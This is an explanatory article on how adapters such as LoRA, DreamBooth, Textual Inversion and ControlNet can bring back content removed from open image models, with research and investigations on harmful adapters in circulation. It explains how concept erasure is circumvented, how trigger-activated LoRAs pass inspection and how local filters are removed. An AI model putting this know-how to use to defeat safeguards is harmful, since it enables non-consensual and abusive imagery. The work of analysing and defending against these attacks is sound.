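# How adapters can re-enable unsafe image generation, and how to guard against it

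## What makes an image model safe, and who can undo it

A text-to-image model is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access. Others publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model draws, and anyone who downloads them can run the model at home. Stable Diffusion, the best known of these open models, became public in August 2022. According to the English High Court judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Smith, 2025), it grew out of work by university researchers in Germany, who trained it on computing resources that Stability AI provided. Stability counted more than 200,000 downloads of the open version by October 2022.

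Users of open models also make and share adapters. An adapter is a small set of added or changed parameters, or an added network, that alters the output of the base model it is attached to. The main kinds are LoRA, DreamBooth, Textual Inversion and ControlNet, which the next section describes. Many adapters have ordinary uses, such as drawing the same cartoon character in more than one image or imitating watercolour. Some restore the model's ability to generate material that its developer worked to keep out, and researchers call making these adapters malicious adaptation. How safe an open model is depends on where its developer put the safeguards and who can access them, which in turn depends on how the model works.

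### How a diffusion model draws

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. The High Court's *Appendix A Glossary of Terms* (2025), attached to the Getty judgment, defines a diffusion model as a system that starts from an image of noise, or an image with noise added, and progressively removes the noise. Noise means random values, like the static on an untuned television.

Training runs the other way, from picture to static. It starts with a captioned picture, such as a photograph of a bicycle. An encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, which a matching decoder can turn back into a picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the whole diffusion process into this compressed space. Diffusion then needed far less computation, which is a large part of why Stable Diffusion runs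 on a home graphics card.

Write $z$ for the latent, $\epsilon$ for random noise of the same size, and $t$ for the noise level, from 1 (almost clean) to $T$ (almost pure static). The training program mixes the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows, so less of the bicycle survives at higher levels. The denoising network, $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the level $t$ and an encoded form of the caption, $c$. Its task is to estimate the noise that went in. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and training adjusts them to lower the loss:

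$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The double bars with the square mean that we subtract the predicted noise from the true noise at every position, square each difference and add up the results. If the true value at one position is 0.8 and the network predicts 0.5, that position contributes 0.09. The $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over captioned pictures, random draws of noise and random noise levels. This simplified loss comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which dropped a weighting term and so shifted the training effort towards heavily noised images, where the task is harder. A network can learn about bicycles by predicting noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats this task as equivalent to predicting the clean picture, since the clean picture can be worked out from the noisy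 one and the noise.

To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, has the network estimate that noise, removes part of it and repeats. The decoder then turns the cleaned latent into a picture. The prompt guides every step. A text encoder (in Stable Diffusion, a ready-made model named CLIP) splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Together these lists form $c$.

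The words reach the picture through the cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues use the standard formula:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q h,\quad K=W_K c,\quad V=W_V c$$

Here $h$ is the network's current representation of the half-formed picture, the three $W$ matrices are learned weights (part of $\theta$), and $d$ is the length of each query and key vector. Each location in the picture has a query, which is a row of $Q$, and each token has a key in $K$ and a value in $V$. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pairing of a location with a token, and the softmax turns each location's scores into shares that add up to one. The location then receives a mix of the tokens' values in those shares. With the prompt "a red kite above a beach", the patch of sky where the kite is forming should draw heavily on "kite" and "red", and the bottom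 of the frame on "beach". *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows these shares as a map for each word. In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention layers appear at four resolutions, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), so a word can influence both the layout and the finer detail.

The training loss measures how accurately the model predicts the noise added to its training images, whether those images are permitted or forbidden. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model by continuing to reduce this loss on their own images.

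Smith accepted expert evidence that a diffusion model learns the statistics of patterns associated with words. The model doesn't contain a library of pictures from which somebody could delete the bad ones, though the experts also agreed that it can sometimes memorize an image and reproduce it almost exactly. The weights of the first Stable Diffusion versions take up 3.44 gigabytes. They were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a dataset of about 220 terabytes, which is some 64,000 times larger. Removing a concept after training therefore means changing weights, and the same weights may serve other concepts too.

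Image model designs have changed since 2022. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, a current open model, describes a "rectified flow transformer" with 32 billion parameters, a different architecture from the U-Net that Stable Diffusion uses for denoising. Much of the research on adapters and defences still uses early Stable Diffusion versions, and its results may not carry over to the newer design.

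### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can add safeguards to an image model's training data, its finished weights, the software around it, and its licence. FLUX.2-dev is a useful example because it has safeguards in all four.

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. According to the model card for *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, its training data contained adult material and the model was unfit for use in products without further safety mechanisms. Stability trained version 2.0 (November 2022) from scratch on data it had filtered with an automatic detector of "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. Black Forest Labs filtered out several categories of NSFW material and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit, to exclude known child sexual abuse material. Outsiders can seldom check this filtering. Smith notes that the model cards for Stable Diffusion XL, the 2023 series,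 no longer recorded how Stability had trained the models.

A person who holds the weights can fine-tune the model on the kinds of images that a data filter removed, though they cannot switch the filter off because it was applied before training. A filtered model may also be able to combine parts it learned from lawful images into a forbidden one, a risk that Black Forest Labs acknowledges.

Concept erasure edits a model's weights after training. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, say that when someone prompts the edited model with the erased concept, the probability that it produces the kind of image the original model produced should be close to zero. *SHIFT* (2026) describes several methods. One fine-tunes the model away from the concept, using a frozen copy of the original as a guide. Another adjusts the cross-attention layers so that the concept's name leads to something neutral, and a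 third rewrites the attention matrices by formula, without training.

Users can't switch off erasure either, because the downloaded file contains only the edited weights. A user who types the erased word gets an image of something else. But further training can restore the concept, often quickly, as a later section shows.

*Capable, Open, and Safe* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) reports that targeted fine-tuning before release cut "vulnerabilities" in the company's FLUX.2 models by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints. An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models with nearly 4,000 prompts, some direct and some disguised. The company acknowledges that these tests "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", which includes LoRA adapters. It expects its safeguards to make such modification harder. That is a reasonable guess, but the figures apply only to the weights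 as released and can't show how safe the models are with an adapter attached.

The surrounding software can also include a prompt filter, which checks the text before the model runs, and an output filter, which checks the finished image. The output filter that came with Stable Diffusion is a separate model. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the research group that published the first weights, lists it as an image-identification model built on CLIP. Someone who runs the software can leave the filter out. Zheng and Yeh call removal trivial, and Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) write in *GIFT* that safety checkers and licences are "not an inherent property" of the model.

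The same kind of filter is a serious obstacle when it runs on a machine the user doesn't control. Black Forest Labs screens text prompts, uploaded images and outputs on its paid interface, partly with filters from Hive and Microsoft. Stability also blocked the prompts that Getty had used to produce its examples of infringing images, as Smith records, and Getty dropped that part of its claim. But a block on a company's servers doesn't affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

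The remaining safeguard is the licence. ScanCode LicenseDB's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) reproduces the terms that came with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose stated purpose is open and responsible use of the model. Licences of this family list prohibited uses. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, which explains the original version of the licence, says that anyone who distributes a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion must pass on the same restrictions. The licence for FLUX.2-dev goes further and requires users to run filters or review images by hand. Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to check that they do.

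No code enforces a licence's restrictions on use, and someone running a model at home can ignore them. A licence has more force against people or businesses that can be identified and contacted. Black Forest Labs sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, and a breach of the licence terms gives it grounds to do so. Some open models have no such restrictions. The company released the smallest FLUX.2 models, with 4 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that does not list forbidden uses. It expects the group of light models that includes these to be the one people run most widely on their own machines, but it also reports that this group showed the fewest vulnerabilities in testing.

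### Three settings

Which of these safeguards still works depends on whose computer the model runs on.

On a private computer, the user controls everything. Smith describes how users usually download the code from one site and the weights from another, then generate images offline. Expert users can change the code and train the model further on their own data. Nobody else sees the prompts or the pictures. Black Forest Labs concedes that no one can withdraw every copy of a model after release. Data filtering and erasure are the only safeguards that still have any technical effect here, and they last until the user fine-tunes the model or attaches someone else's adapter.

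Sites that host adapters, such as Hugging Face and CivitAI, store and distribute files and need not generate any images. The Hugging Face page for FLUX.2-dev alone lists 65 adapters and about 320,000 downloads of the model in a month. A site's operators can inspect an adapter file, its description and any sample images the uploader adds. They can't filter prompts or outputs when people run the model on their own computers. They can refuse a file or take it down, but they first have to judge what the adapter does.

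A generation service keeps the weights on its own machines and sends back only pictures. Stability ran its DreamStudio website this way, and later a platform for software developers whose subscribers could request images but not download weights. Stability never published the weights of one model, Stable Diffusion 1.6. All four safeguards can hold here, except when a service lets customers load their own adapters. Customers can then change the weights, so the service relies much more on its filters.

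| Safeguard | Private computer | Site hosting adapters | Generation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Holds until someone fine-tunes the model or attaches an adapter | A hosted adapter can undo it for everyone who downloads the file | Holds unless the service loads customers' adapters |
| Concept erasure | Same | Same | Same |
| Prompt and output filters | The user can remove them | Nothing to check, as the site generates no images | Hold; the customer cannot reach them |
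| Licence | The user can ignore it | Gives grounds for removing a file | Binds the operator and gives grounds for closing accounts |

One company can hold two of these positions at once. The Hugging Face page for FLUX.2-dev offers the model files for download and also lets visitors generate images through outside providers, so anyone assessing a claim about "the platform" has to check which activity it refers to.

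### What "unsafe" covers

Unsafe images fall into four categories: sexual images of real people made without their consent, child sexual abuse material, other abusive imagery such as gore or the promotion of self-harm, and unauthorized copies of a person's likeness or an artist's style. Zheng and Yeh's term "malicious adaptation" covers a similar range, from sexual content to copies of artists' work and celebrities' images. Grouping these together makes sense mathematically because the loss function is the same whatever the images show.

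These differ widely in law and in severity. Child sexual abuse material is a matter for criminal law. A sexual image of a real person harms someone identifiable, and the rules vary more from place to place. Gore is often lawful, and each service decides how much to allow; Black Forest Labs lets developers adjust its gore filter to suit legitimate uses. Imitating a painter's style may break no law, even if the painter objects. A later section gives the legal definitions, but the distinctions matter here because a protection that fails one time in ten might be welcome to a painter and still be inadequate against child abuse imagery.

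Most published experiments test the most serious cases only through benign proxies, which are lawful, harmless concepts that stand in for the harmful one. To test their defence against the relearning of erased concepts, Zheng and Yeh used eight artistic styles and ten classes of object, including parachutes. Abdalla and colleagues used ten styles and 26 objects, and in one test they treated a plush tortoise as the forbidden concept. Both teams also ran tests with explicit content. Proxies are unavoidable for child sexual abuse material, because fine-tuning a model on the real thing to test a defence would mean possessing illegal images and probably producing more.

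Tests that use a plush tortoise are still a limited guide to how well a defence blocks nudity, which is what its eventual users care about. Blocking the tortoise is probably easier because it is a single object with a fixed appearance, while nudity is a broad category that a model can produce in many ways, including by combining things it learned separately and lawfully.

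## How four kinds of adapter change the output

Textual Inversion changes the images a base model produces by changing the encoded prompt $c$. DreamBooth and LoRA change the model's weights $\theta$, and ControlNet feeds an extra signal into the denoising network's layers while it runs. Where an adapter acts largely determines how much removed content it could bring back.

### Textual Inversion

Before a text encoder does anything else with a prompt, it looks up each token in a table and fetches a list of numbers, the token's vector. The word "teapot" has a vector, but my grandmother's chipped blue teapot does not. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, added one. They picked a placeholder word, $S_*$, and searched for the vector that would make an unchanged model draw the particular object. The user supplies a few photographs. The program pairs them with neutral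 captions such as "A photo of $S_*$" and adjusts the vector to lower the usual noise-prediction loss:

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y,v))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption, and $c(y,v)$ is its encoded form when $S_*$ has the vector $v$. The "arg min" is the value of $v$ that makes the expression smallest. Textual Inversion adjusts only $v$ and keeps $\theta$ and the text encoder's weights fixed.

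The resulting adapter file is only about 3 kilobytes, because a word vector in early Stable Diffusion has 768 numbers of four bytes each. The user loads it and then writes $S_*$ like any other word, as in "an oil painting of $S_*$".

One vector can hold a lot of detail about an object. Gal and colleagues asked paid workers to describe each object well enough for an artist to recreate it, then used the descriptions as prompts. The descriptions missed details such as the colour pattern on a teapot, which the learned vector reproduced. The team also used CLIP features to score how similar the generated images were to the photographs. Images made with one learned word scored about as well as photographs drawn at random from the training set. Adding a second or third learned word did not improve the likeness and made the object harder to place in new scenes. However, CLIP features reflect what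 a picture shows more than exact shape, and Gal and colleagues list precise shapes among the method's weaknesses. In 2022, they also judged that the method did not preserve a person's identity well enough for forged pictures of individuals to be a concern.

Since $\theta$ never changes, Textual Inversion can produce only pictures that the base model could already draw, given the right input. This still leaves a wide range, because the search can arrive at any list of 768 numbers, including many that match no written word, whereas a typed prompt can use only the vectors in the table. The model had presumably never been trained on images of the teapot, but it could still assemble one from shapes, glazes and patterns that it had learned elsewhere.

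Textual Inversion may undo concept erasure if the developer's edit mostly breaks the link between a word and its image. The ability to draw the image stays in the weights, and a newly learned word vector may trigger it. Textual Inversion can't bring back a concept that the model has really lost the ability to draw. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) examined seven erasure methods, recreated supposedly erased concepts using only learned word vectors, and concluded that the methods were probably acting as input filters.

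### DreamBooth

DreamBooth, which appeared in the same month as Textual Inversion, trains the network itself. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that methods that keep the model frozen are limited by what it can express. They fine-tuned the weights on a few photographs of one subject and tied the subject to a rare token, written as [V].

For photographs of a particular dog, every caption reads "a [V] dog". A familiar word such as "special" would be a poor choice for [V] because training would first have to undo its existing meaning. The class noun, "dog", lets the model reuse what it can already draw of dogs, such as how they sit and what they look like from the side. A test on five subjects measured similarity to the real subject using DINO, a vision network whose features can distinguish two members of the same class. The score, where higher means a closer match, was 0.744 with the correct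 noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When a backpack was labelled as a can, some of the resulting backpacks were cylindrical.

Fine-tuning on one dog has a side effect. The words "a dog" also start to produce that dog, and the model gradually loses its ability to draw others. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift, and they counter it with a prior-preservation loss. Before training, the original model generates a set of ordinary dogs from the prompt "a dog". Training then works on both sets of pictures together:

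$$L_{\text{DB}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{pr}}_{t'},t',c_{\text{pr}})\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The first term covers the user's photographs, with the caption "a [V] dog" encoded as $c$. The second covers the generated dogs, $z^{\text{pr}}$, with "a dog" encoded as $c_{\text{pr}}$ and with its own noise $\epsilon'$ and noise level $t'$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. (The original paper writes the loss in terms of the predicted clean picture and adds weights for different noise levels. The noise-prediction form here expresses the same idea.)

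The second loss term largely worked as intended, making other members of the class look less like the trained subject. Ruiz and colleagues tested it on 15 subjects with Google's Imagen model, and that similarity was 0.664 without the term and 0.493 with it. The likeness of the subject itself also weakened slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684. The term matters when inspecting such a model because it trains the model to behave normally whenever the rare token is absent.

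DreamBooth reproduced subjects more faithfully than Textual Inversion did. On Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth scored 0.668 for likeness and Textual Inversion scored 0.569, while the real photographs scored 0.774 against each other. People shown pairs of images preferred DreamBooth's likeness 68 percent of the time and Textual Inversion's 22 percent. DreamBooth's inventors ran the comparison using Textual Inversion's published settings, which were for a different model, so some of the gap may come from tuning. DreamBooth would still be expected to do better because it can change much more of the model.

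A subject adapter also relies heavily on the base model. Ruiz and colleagues trained on four frontal pictures of a cat and then generated it from behind, with consistent markings. The markings came from the photographs, but the back view came from what the base model had learned about other cats. Someone who adds a subject can therefore combine it with anything the base model can already generate, which is a reason for developers to filter training data even though people can fine-tune the model later.

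Ruiz and colleagues got the best likeness by training every layer of the denoising network. The output is then a complete model, which takes up about 3.4 gigabytes for the first Stable Diffusion versions. Other versions of DreamBooth train less. Zheng and Yeh describe it as fine-tuning a subset of the weights, such as the cross-attention layers. People also commonly apply the DreamBooth recipe, with its rare token and class noun, and store the resulting change as a LoRA. A file labelled "LoRA" may well contain a DreamBooth subject, because DreamBooth is a way of training and LoRA is a way of storing what changed.

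### LoRA

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It came from work on text, where Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to customize GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, without storing a full copy for each task. Most of a neural network's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, that multiply whatever passes through a layer. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and adds a correction, $\Delta W$, that is the product of two thin matrices:

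$$W+\Delta W=W+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

$W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix. $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, so their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

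The saving is easy to calculate. A matrix of 1280 by 1280 contains

$$1280\times1280=1{,}638{,}400$$

numbers. A rank-16 correction needs 1280 by 16 numbers for $B$ and 16 by 1280 for $A$:

$$2\times1280\times16=40{,}960$$

The correction contains about 41,000 numbers, 2.5 percent as many as the original matrix. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 82 kilobytes. Corrections for a hundred matrices of this size would need roughly 8 megabytes, consistent with the usual description of a LoRA as a file of a few megabytes. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 and cut the storage needed per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

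Rank 16 is also the most common choice among image LoRAs. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 63,288 of them on a large hosting platform. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) Of the LoRAs whose files revealed the rank, 47.4 percent had rank 16. Of those with identifiable layers, 13.1 percent changed the attention layers alone, while 64.2 percent also changed other layers, such as the feed-forward layers that process each location separately. A defence that covers only cross-attention would therefore miss much of what these adapters change.

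LoRA only needs a model to have weight matrices it can adjust, so it carried over easily to newer image models. Of the surveyed adapters with a recorded base model, more than two-thirds were for the FLUX family and 4 percent were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which much of the defence research uses.

A user can keep the LoRA as a separate file or merge it into the model by adding $BA$ to $W$ and saving the result. Hu and colleagues recommend merging because the merged model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting $BA$ restores the old weights. A hosting site that receives a merged adapter gets an ordinary full-size model, with no separate $A$ and $B$ to inspect.

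### Why so few numbers are enough

A correction of rank one shows how a small file can have a large effect. Africa and colleagues use it as a simplified picture of an adapter that has learned one subject:

$$\Delta W=\gamma\,w\,a^{\top},\qquad \Delta W\,x=\gamma\,(a^{\top}x)\,w$$

The input $x$ is the list of numbers that reaches the layer, and the vector $a$ is the cue. Multiplying $a$ and $x$ entry by entry and adding the results gives a single number, $a^{\top}x$, which is large when the input resembles the cue and zero when the two have nothing in common. The adapter adds the direction $w$ to the output with strength $\gamma$.

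Suppose the layer handles only two numbers and the original matrix $W$ is the identity, which passes every input through unchanged. Let $a=(0,1)$, $w=(1,0)$ and $\gamma=2$. Then

$$W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(0,1)$ matches the cue exactly, so the adapter adds $2\times1\times(1,0)$ and the output is $(2,1)$. For the input $(1,0)$, the product $a^{\top}x$ is zero, so the output stays $(1,0)$. An input with a trace of the cue, such as $(1,\,0.1)$, becomes $(1.2,\,0.1)$, a slight change that might be hard to notice in a picture.

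In a 1280 by 1280 layer, a cue and a direction together take 2,560 numbers. A rank-16 LoRA adds the sum of 16 such pairs to each layer it modifies. The rest of the network can already turn an internal signal into shapes, light and texture, so the LoRA doesn't need to store a full description of a teapot.

Hu and colleagues found support for this in GPT-3. On a task that converts questions into database queries, corrections of rank 1 to two kinds of attention matrix gave 73.4 percent accuracy, and rank 64 gave 73.5. They then examined a rank-4 correction in one layer. In the directions that the correction used, the original matrix had a strength of 0.32, compared with 21.67 in its own four strongest directions and 0.02 in four random ones. So the correction used directions in which the original matrix was weak but not empty, and its strength there was 6.91, about 21.5 times the original's.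 On their reading, LoRA amplifies features that the model has learned but not emphasized.

That evidence comes from one layer of a language model, and image models may differ. Hu and colleagues also warn that a small rank won't suit every task. For example, if a task is in a different language from the one the model was trained on, retraining all the weights could certainly do better. A compact adapter works best when the base model already has most of the necessary ability.

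#### Why an adapter can look harmless

The same arithmetic explains how an adapter can pass a casual inspection. Some adapters respond to a trigger, a word or token that activates what the adapter has learned. In a cross-attention layer, the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply the encoded tokens of the prompt. Suppose a LoRA corrects $W_V$ and its cue $a$ lines up with the trigger's encoding. If the prompt contains the trigger, the LoRA adds the direction $w$ to the picture wherever the image attends to that token. If it doesn't, $a^{\top}x$ is near zero, and the base model draws more or less what it would have drawn without the adapter.

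A LoRA can be trained to draw one cartoon fox in response to an invented word. Someone who tests it with "a bowl of fruit" and "a street at night" will get fruit and a street, with no sign of the fox. DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss makes the cartoon fox even harder to find, since it trains the model to keep drawing ordinary foxes for the word "fox". Africa and colleagues note that adapters can hide harmful abilities behind triggers in this way. Clean sample images are therefore weak evidence that an adapter is safe, and generating more of them won't help a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger.

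Real adapters are more complicated than the two-number example. The text encoder blends each token with its neighbours, dozens of layers act in turn, and some of the effect usually leaks into other prompts, as in language drift. An adapter may also have no trigger. In a watercolour LoRA, the cue can match something present in nearly every input, so every picture comes out as a watercolour. The direction $w$ remains in the file whether or not anyone types the trigger. A later section describes how Africa and colleagues use it to identify an adapter's subject without generating images.

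### ControlNet

*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduces ControlNet, a second network that steers the image model using a guide image supplied by the user. The guide can be a line drawing, a stick figure showing a pose, or a depth map, in which brightness shows how far away each point is. This lets users specify a layout that is hard to describe in words.

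They start with a block, a group of layers in the base model. It takes in a grid of features $x$ and produces $F(x;\Theta)$, where $\Theta$ stands for its weights. They lock those weights and make a copy, $\Theta_c$, that training can change. Two small connecting layers, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, link the copy to the original. With $s$ for the encoded guide image, the output becomes

$$y_c=F(x;\Theta)+Z_2\big(F(x+Z_1(s);\Theta_c)\big)$$

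The first term is the original block, unchanged. The second is the contribution of the copy, which receives the same features plus the guide. Zhang and colleagues call the connecting layers zero convolutions because all their weights start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at the start of training, and the model produces the same images as before. The connecting weights then grow from zero, so random values can't damage the copied weights early on. LoRA's matrix $B$ also starts at zero, with the same effect on the first step.

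Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 25 blocks: 12 that encode the picture into coarser and coarser grids, one in the middle, and 12 that rebuild it. ControlNet copies the encoding blocks and the middle one, then adds the copies' output to the half of the network that rebuilds the picture. This makes it a large adapter, with files for early Stable Diffusion ranging from about 700 megabytes to 1.5 gigabytes, depending on numerical precision.

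The guide influences the picture but doesn't fully determine it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave the model maps showing which regions should be sky, road and so on, then used a separate program to identify those regions in the finished images. The overlap with the requested map was 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same program scored only 0.58 on real photographs, so part of the shortfall comes from the program's own errors.

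ControlNet can also work without a prompt. Given a sketch of a house and no text, it usually draws a house. The team compared it with a stripped-down version that replaced each copied block with a single layer. When users ranked images made from 20 sketches, the full version averaged 4.28 out of 5 for faithfulness to the sketch, and the stripped-down version averaged 4.09. But the stripped-down version failed when the prompt was missing or vague, so the copied blocks seem to be needed to recognize what the sketch shows. A generation service's prompt filter may therefore have no text to check, so the service also needs to examine the guide images and the finished pictures.

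There is less safety evidence on ControlNet than on the other three adapters. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues described here measure image quality and faithfulness to the guide, and none tests a model with content removed. Zheng and Yeh tested their defence against LoRA, DreamBooth and Textual Inversion but not against ControlNet. For now, any estimate of what a ControlNet could restore has to be based on how it is built.

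### What each adapter can restore

A model may be unable to draw parachutes because its developer erased the concept or because a data filter removed every picture of one before training.

Textual Inversion works on the erased model if the model can still draw parachutes and has only lost the link between the word and that ability. The filtered model may not be able to draw parachutes at all. Textual Inversion's search could still find a vector for something similar, perhaps a striped dome of fabric that combines features of tents and umbrellas.

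DreamBooth and LoRA don't depend on leftovers in the same way, because they change the weights and so can learn parachutes from photographs in either case. The erased model is probably easier to adapt, if LoRA tends to amplify weak features as it did in GPT-3. Zheng and Yeh report that LoRA easily relearns erased concepts, but quick relearning doesn't prove that the concept was still there. A model that can draw tents, ropes and people in mid-air has most of what it needs to draw a parachute, and it might learn the rest quickly even if its training images included no parachutes.

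ControlNet leaves the base model's weights unchanged and supplies a layout. If parachutes have been removed from a model, a drawing of a canopy with cords could lead it to fill in those shapes with fabric and rope, which it can still draw. The result might look enough like a parachute to defeat the purpose of the removal. An outline would help much less with something that depends on surface detail, such as one painter's brushwork, because it contains none. This division between structure and appearance is a rule of thumb, since a ControlNet contains a trained copy of half the network, which has ample capacity for more than layout. Someone would have to measure whether it also supplies appearance.

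| Adapter | What training changes | What stays fixed | Typical size, early Stable Diffusion | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | One word vector | Text encoder and denoising network | About 3 kilobytes | Content the model can still draw but no longer links to a word |
| DreamBooth | Some or all of the weights | Any layers left out of training | About 3.4 gigabytes as a full model; a few megabytes as a LoRA | Remaining content, and subjects new to the model |
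| LoRA | The thin matrices $A$ and $B$ | All the original weights | A few megabytes, more at high rank | Remaining content, and new subjects or styles within the limits of its rank |
| ControlNet | A copy of the encoder and its connecting layers | The original network | About 0.7 to 1.5 gigabytes | Layouts and poses, filled in with what the model can already draw (inferred from its design) |

A claim that a model "resists adapters" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which adapters were tested. A model that withstands Textual Inversion, which tests what remains in its weights, may still fail against a LoRA, which can add something new to them. File size is also a poor guide to risk. A 3-kilobyte word vector can recover a badly erased concept, while a ControlNet hundreds of thousands of times larger may only control a figure's pose.

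### Using adapters together

Nothing restricts a user to one adapter. Two LoRAs for the same base model simply add up:

$$W+B_1A_1+B_2A_2$$

Adapters can be combined, so an illustrator could use one file for a character, another for watercolour and a third for the pose. Gal and colleagues put a learned word for an object and another for a style into one prompt, and the model combined them, though it struggled to place two learned objects side by side. Zhang and colleagues added the outputs of a pose ControlNet and a depth ControlNet with no further adjustment. They also attached ControlNets, without retraining, to models that other people had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion.

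Two adapters' corrections add exactly within a single matrix, but their combined effect on the whole network is harder to predict. Each layer passes its altered output to the next, and two adapters that respond to similar cues can strengthen or spoil each other's effect. Testing each adapter separately won't reliably show what they do together. A hosting site reviews files one at a time and can't control which ones people combine after downloading them.

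Image-prompt adapters let the user introduce a new subject without training anything. *IP-Adapter* (2023) describes one with about 22 million parameters, or roughly 44 megabytes at two bytes each. The adapter gives the model a separate cross-attention path for features taken from a reference picture, alongside the usual path for text. If the user supplies a photograph of a teapot and a prompt, both influence the result. An adapter trained on a base model also works on models fine-tuned from it.

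A LoRA of one subject contains some record of that subject in its weights. But a general image-prompt adapter is the same file whether the reference picture shows a teapot or a real person, and a general-purpose ControlNet is the same for every guide image, so screening these files can't reveal what images someone will later use with them.

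## Deciding what to prevent: evidence on harmful adapters in circulation

You can't tell from a general-purpose ControlNet what its owner plans to do with it, but people who share a LoRA of a particular person usually label it with that person's name. Researchers have used such names, along with tags and descriptions, to work out which harmful adapters people ask for, make and share. Developers who can't defend against everything can use these findings to decide what to prevent first.

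Four recent investigations cover different parts of this activity. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied demand by collecting "bounties" on Civitai, which are requests that offer virtual currency for the best submission. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the files people had uploaded to Civitai and Hugging Face. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied two online forums where people exchange files, advice and links to commercial apps. The fourth is a June 2026 news investigation by Transformer, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. The first two count any realistic synthetic image of an identifiable person as a deepfake, whether or not it is sexual.

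| Investigation | Sample and dates | Method | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | 4,847 requests on Civitai, October 2023 to January 2025 | Civitai's own image ratings, plus a language model that sorted requests by theme; a person checked every request it marked as a deepfake | Ends before Civitai tightened its rules in May 2025 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 34,439 models and adapters with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, from November 2022 to the end of 2024; a closer study of 15,349 on both sites | Tags and download counts; hand-labelling of names and descriptions in the closer study | Public files only; depends on honest tagging |
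| Medeiros and colleagues | 282,154 comments on an anonymous forum and 78,308 posts and comments on a discussion site, June 9 to November 21, 2025 | Hand-labelled comments, then automatic labelling of the rest; a keyword search for commercial apps | Text only; over 95 percent of the anonymous forum's comments have no lasting username |
| Transformer | More than a dozen LoRAs from one Hugging Face user, and others on the site, June 2026 | Reporters examined file names and the site's policy | Examples, with no estimate of the total |

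### Whether LoRA dominates

LoRAs made up about 60 percent of the requests that Ghosh and colleagues collected, and finished images another 30 percent. The LoRA share was apparently higher among deepfake requests. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* attributes a figure of 86 percent to the researchers, but the text of their paper doesn't include it, so it is best treated as second-hand. Hawkins and colleagues found a similar share among files already on the site, where 80 percent of the "Celebrity" models had a LoRA tag. On the anonymous forum, LoRAs came up in 13,834 comments and full models in 10,009.

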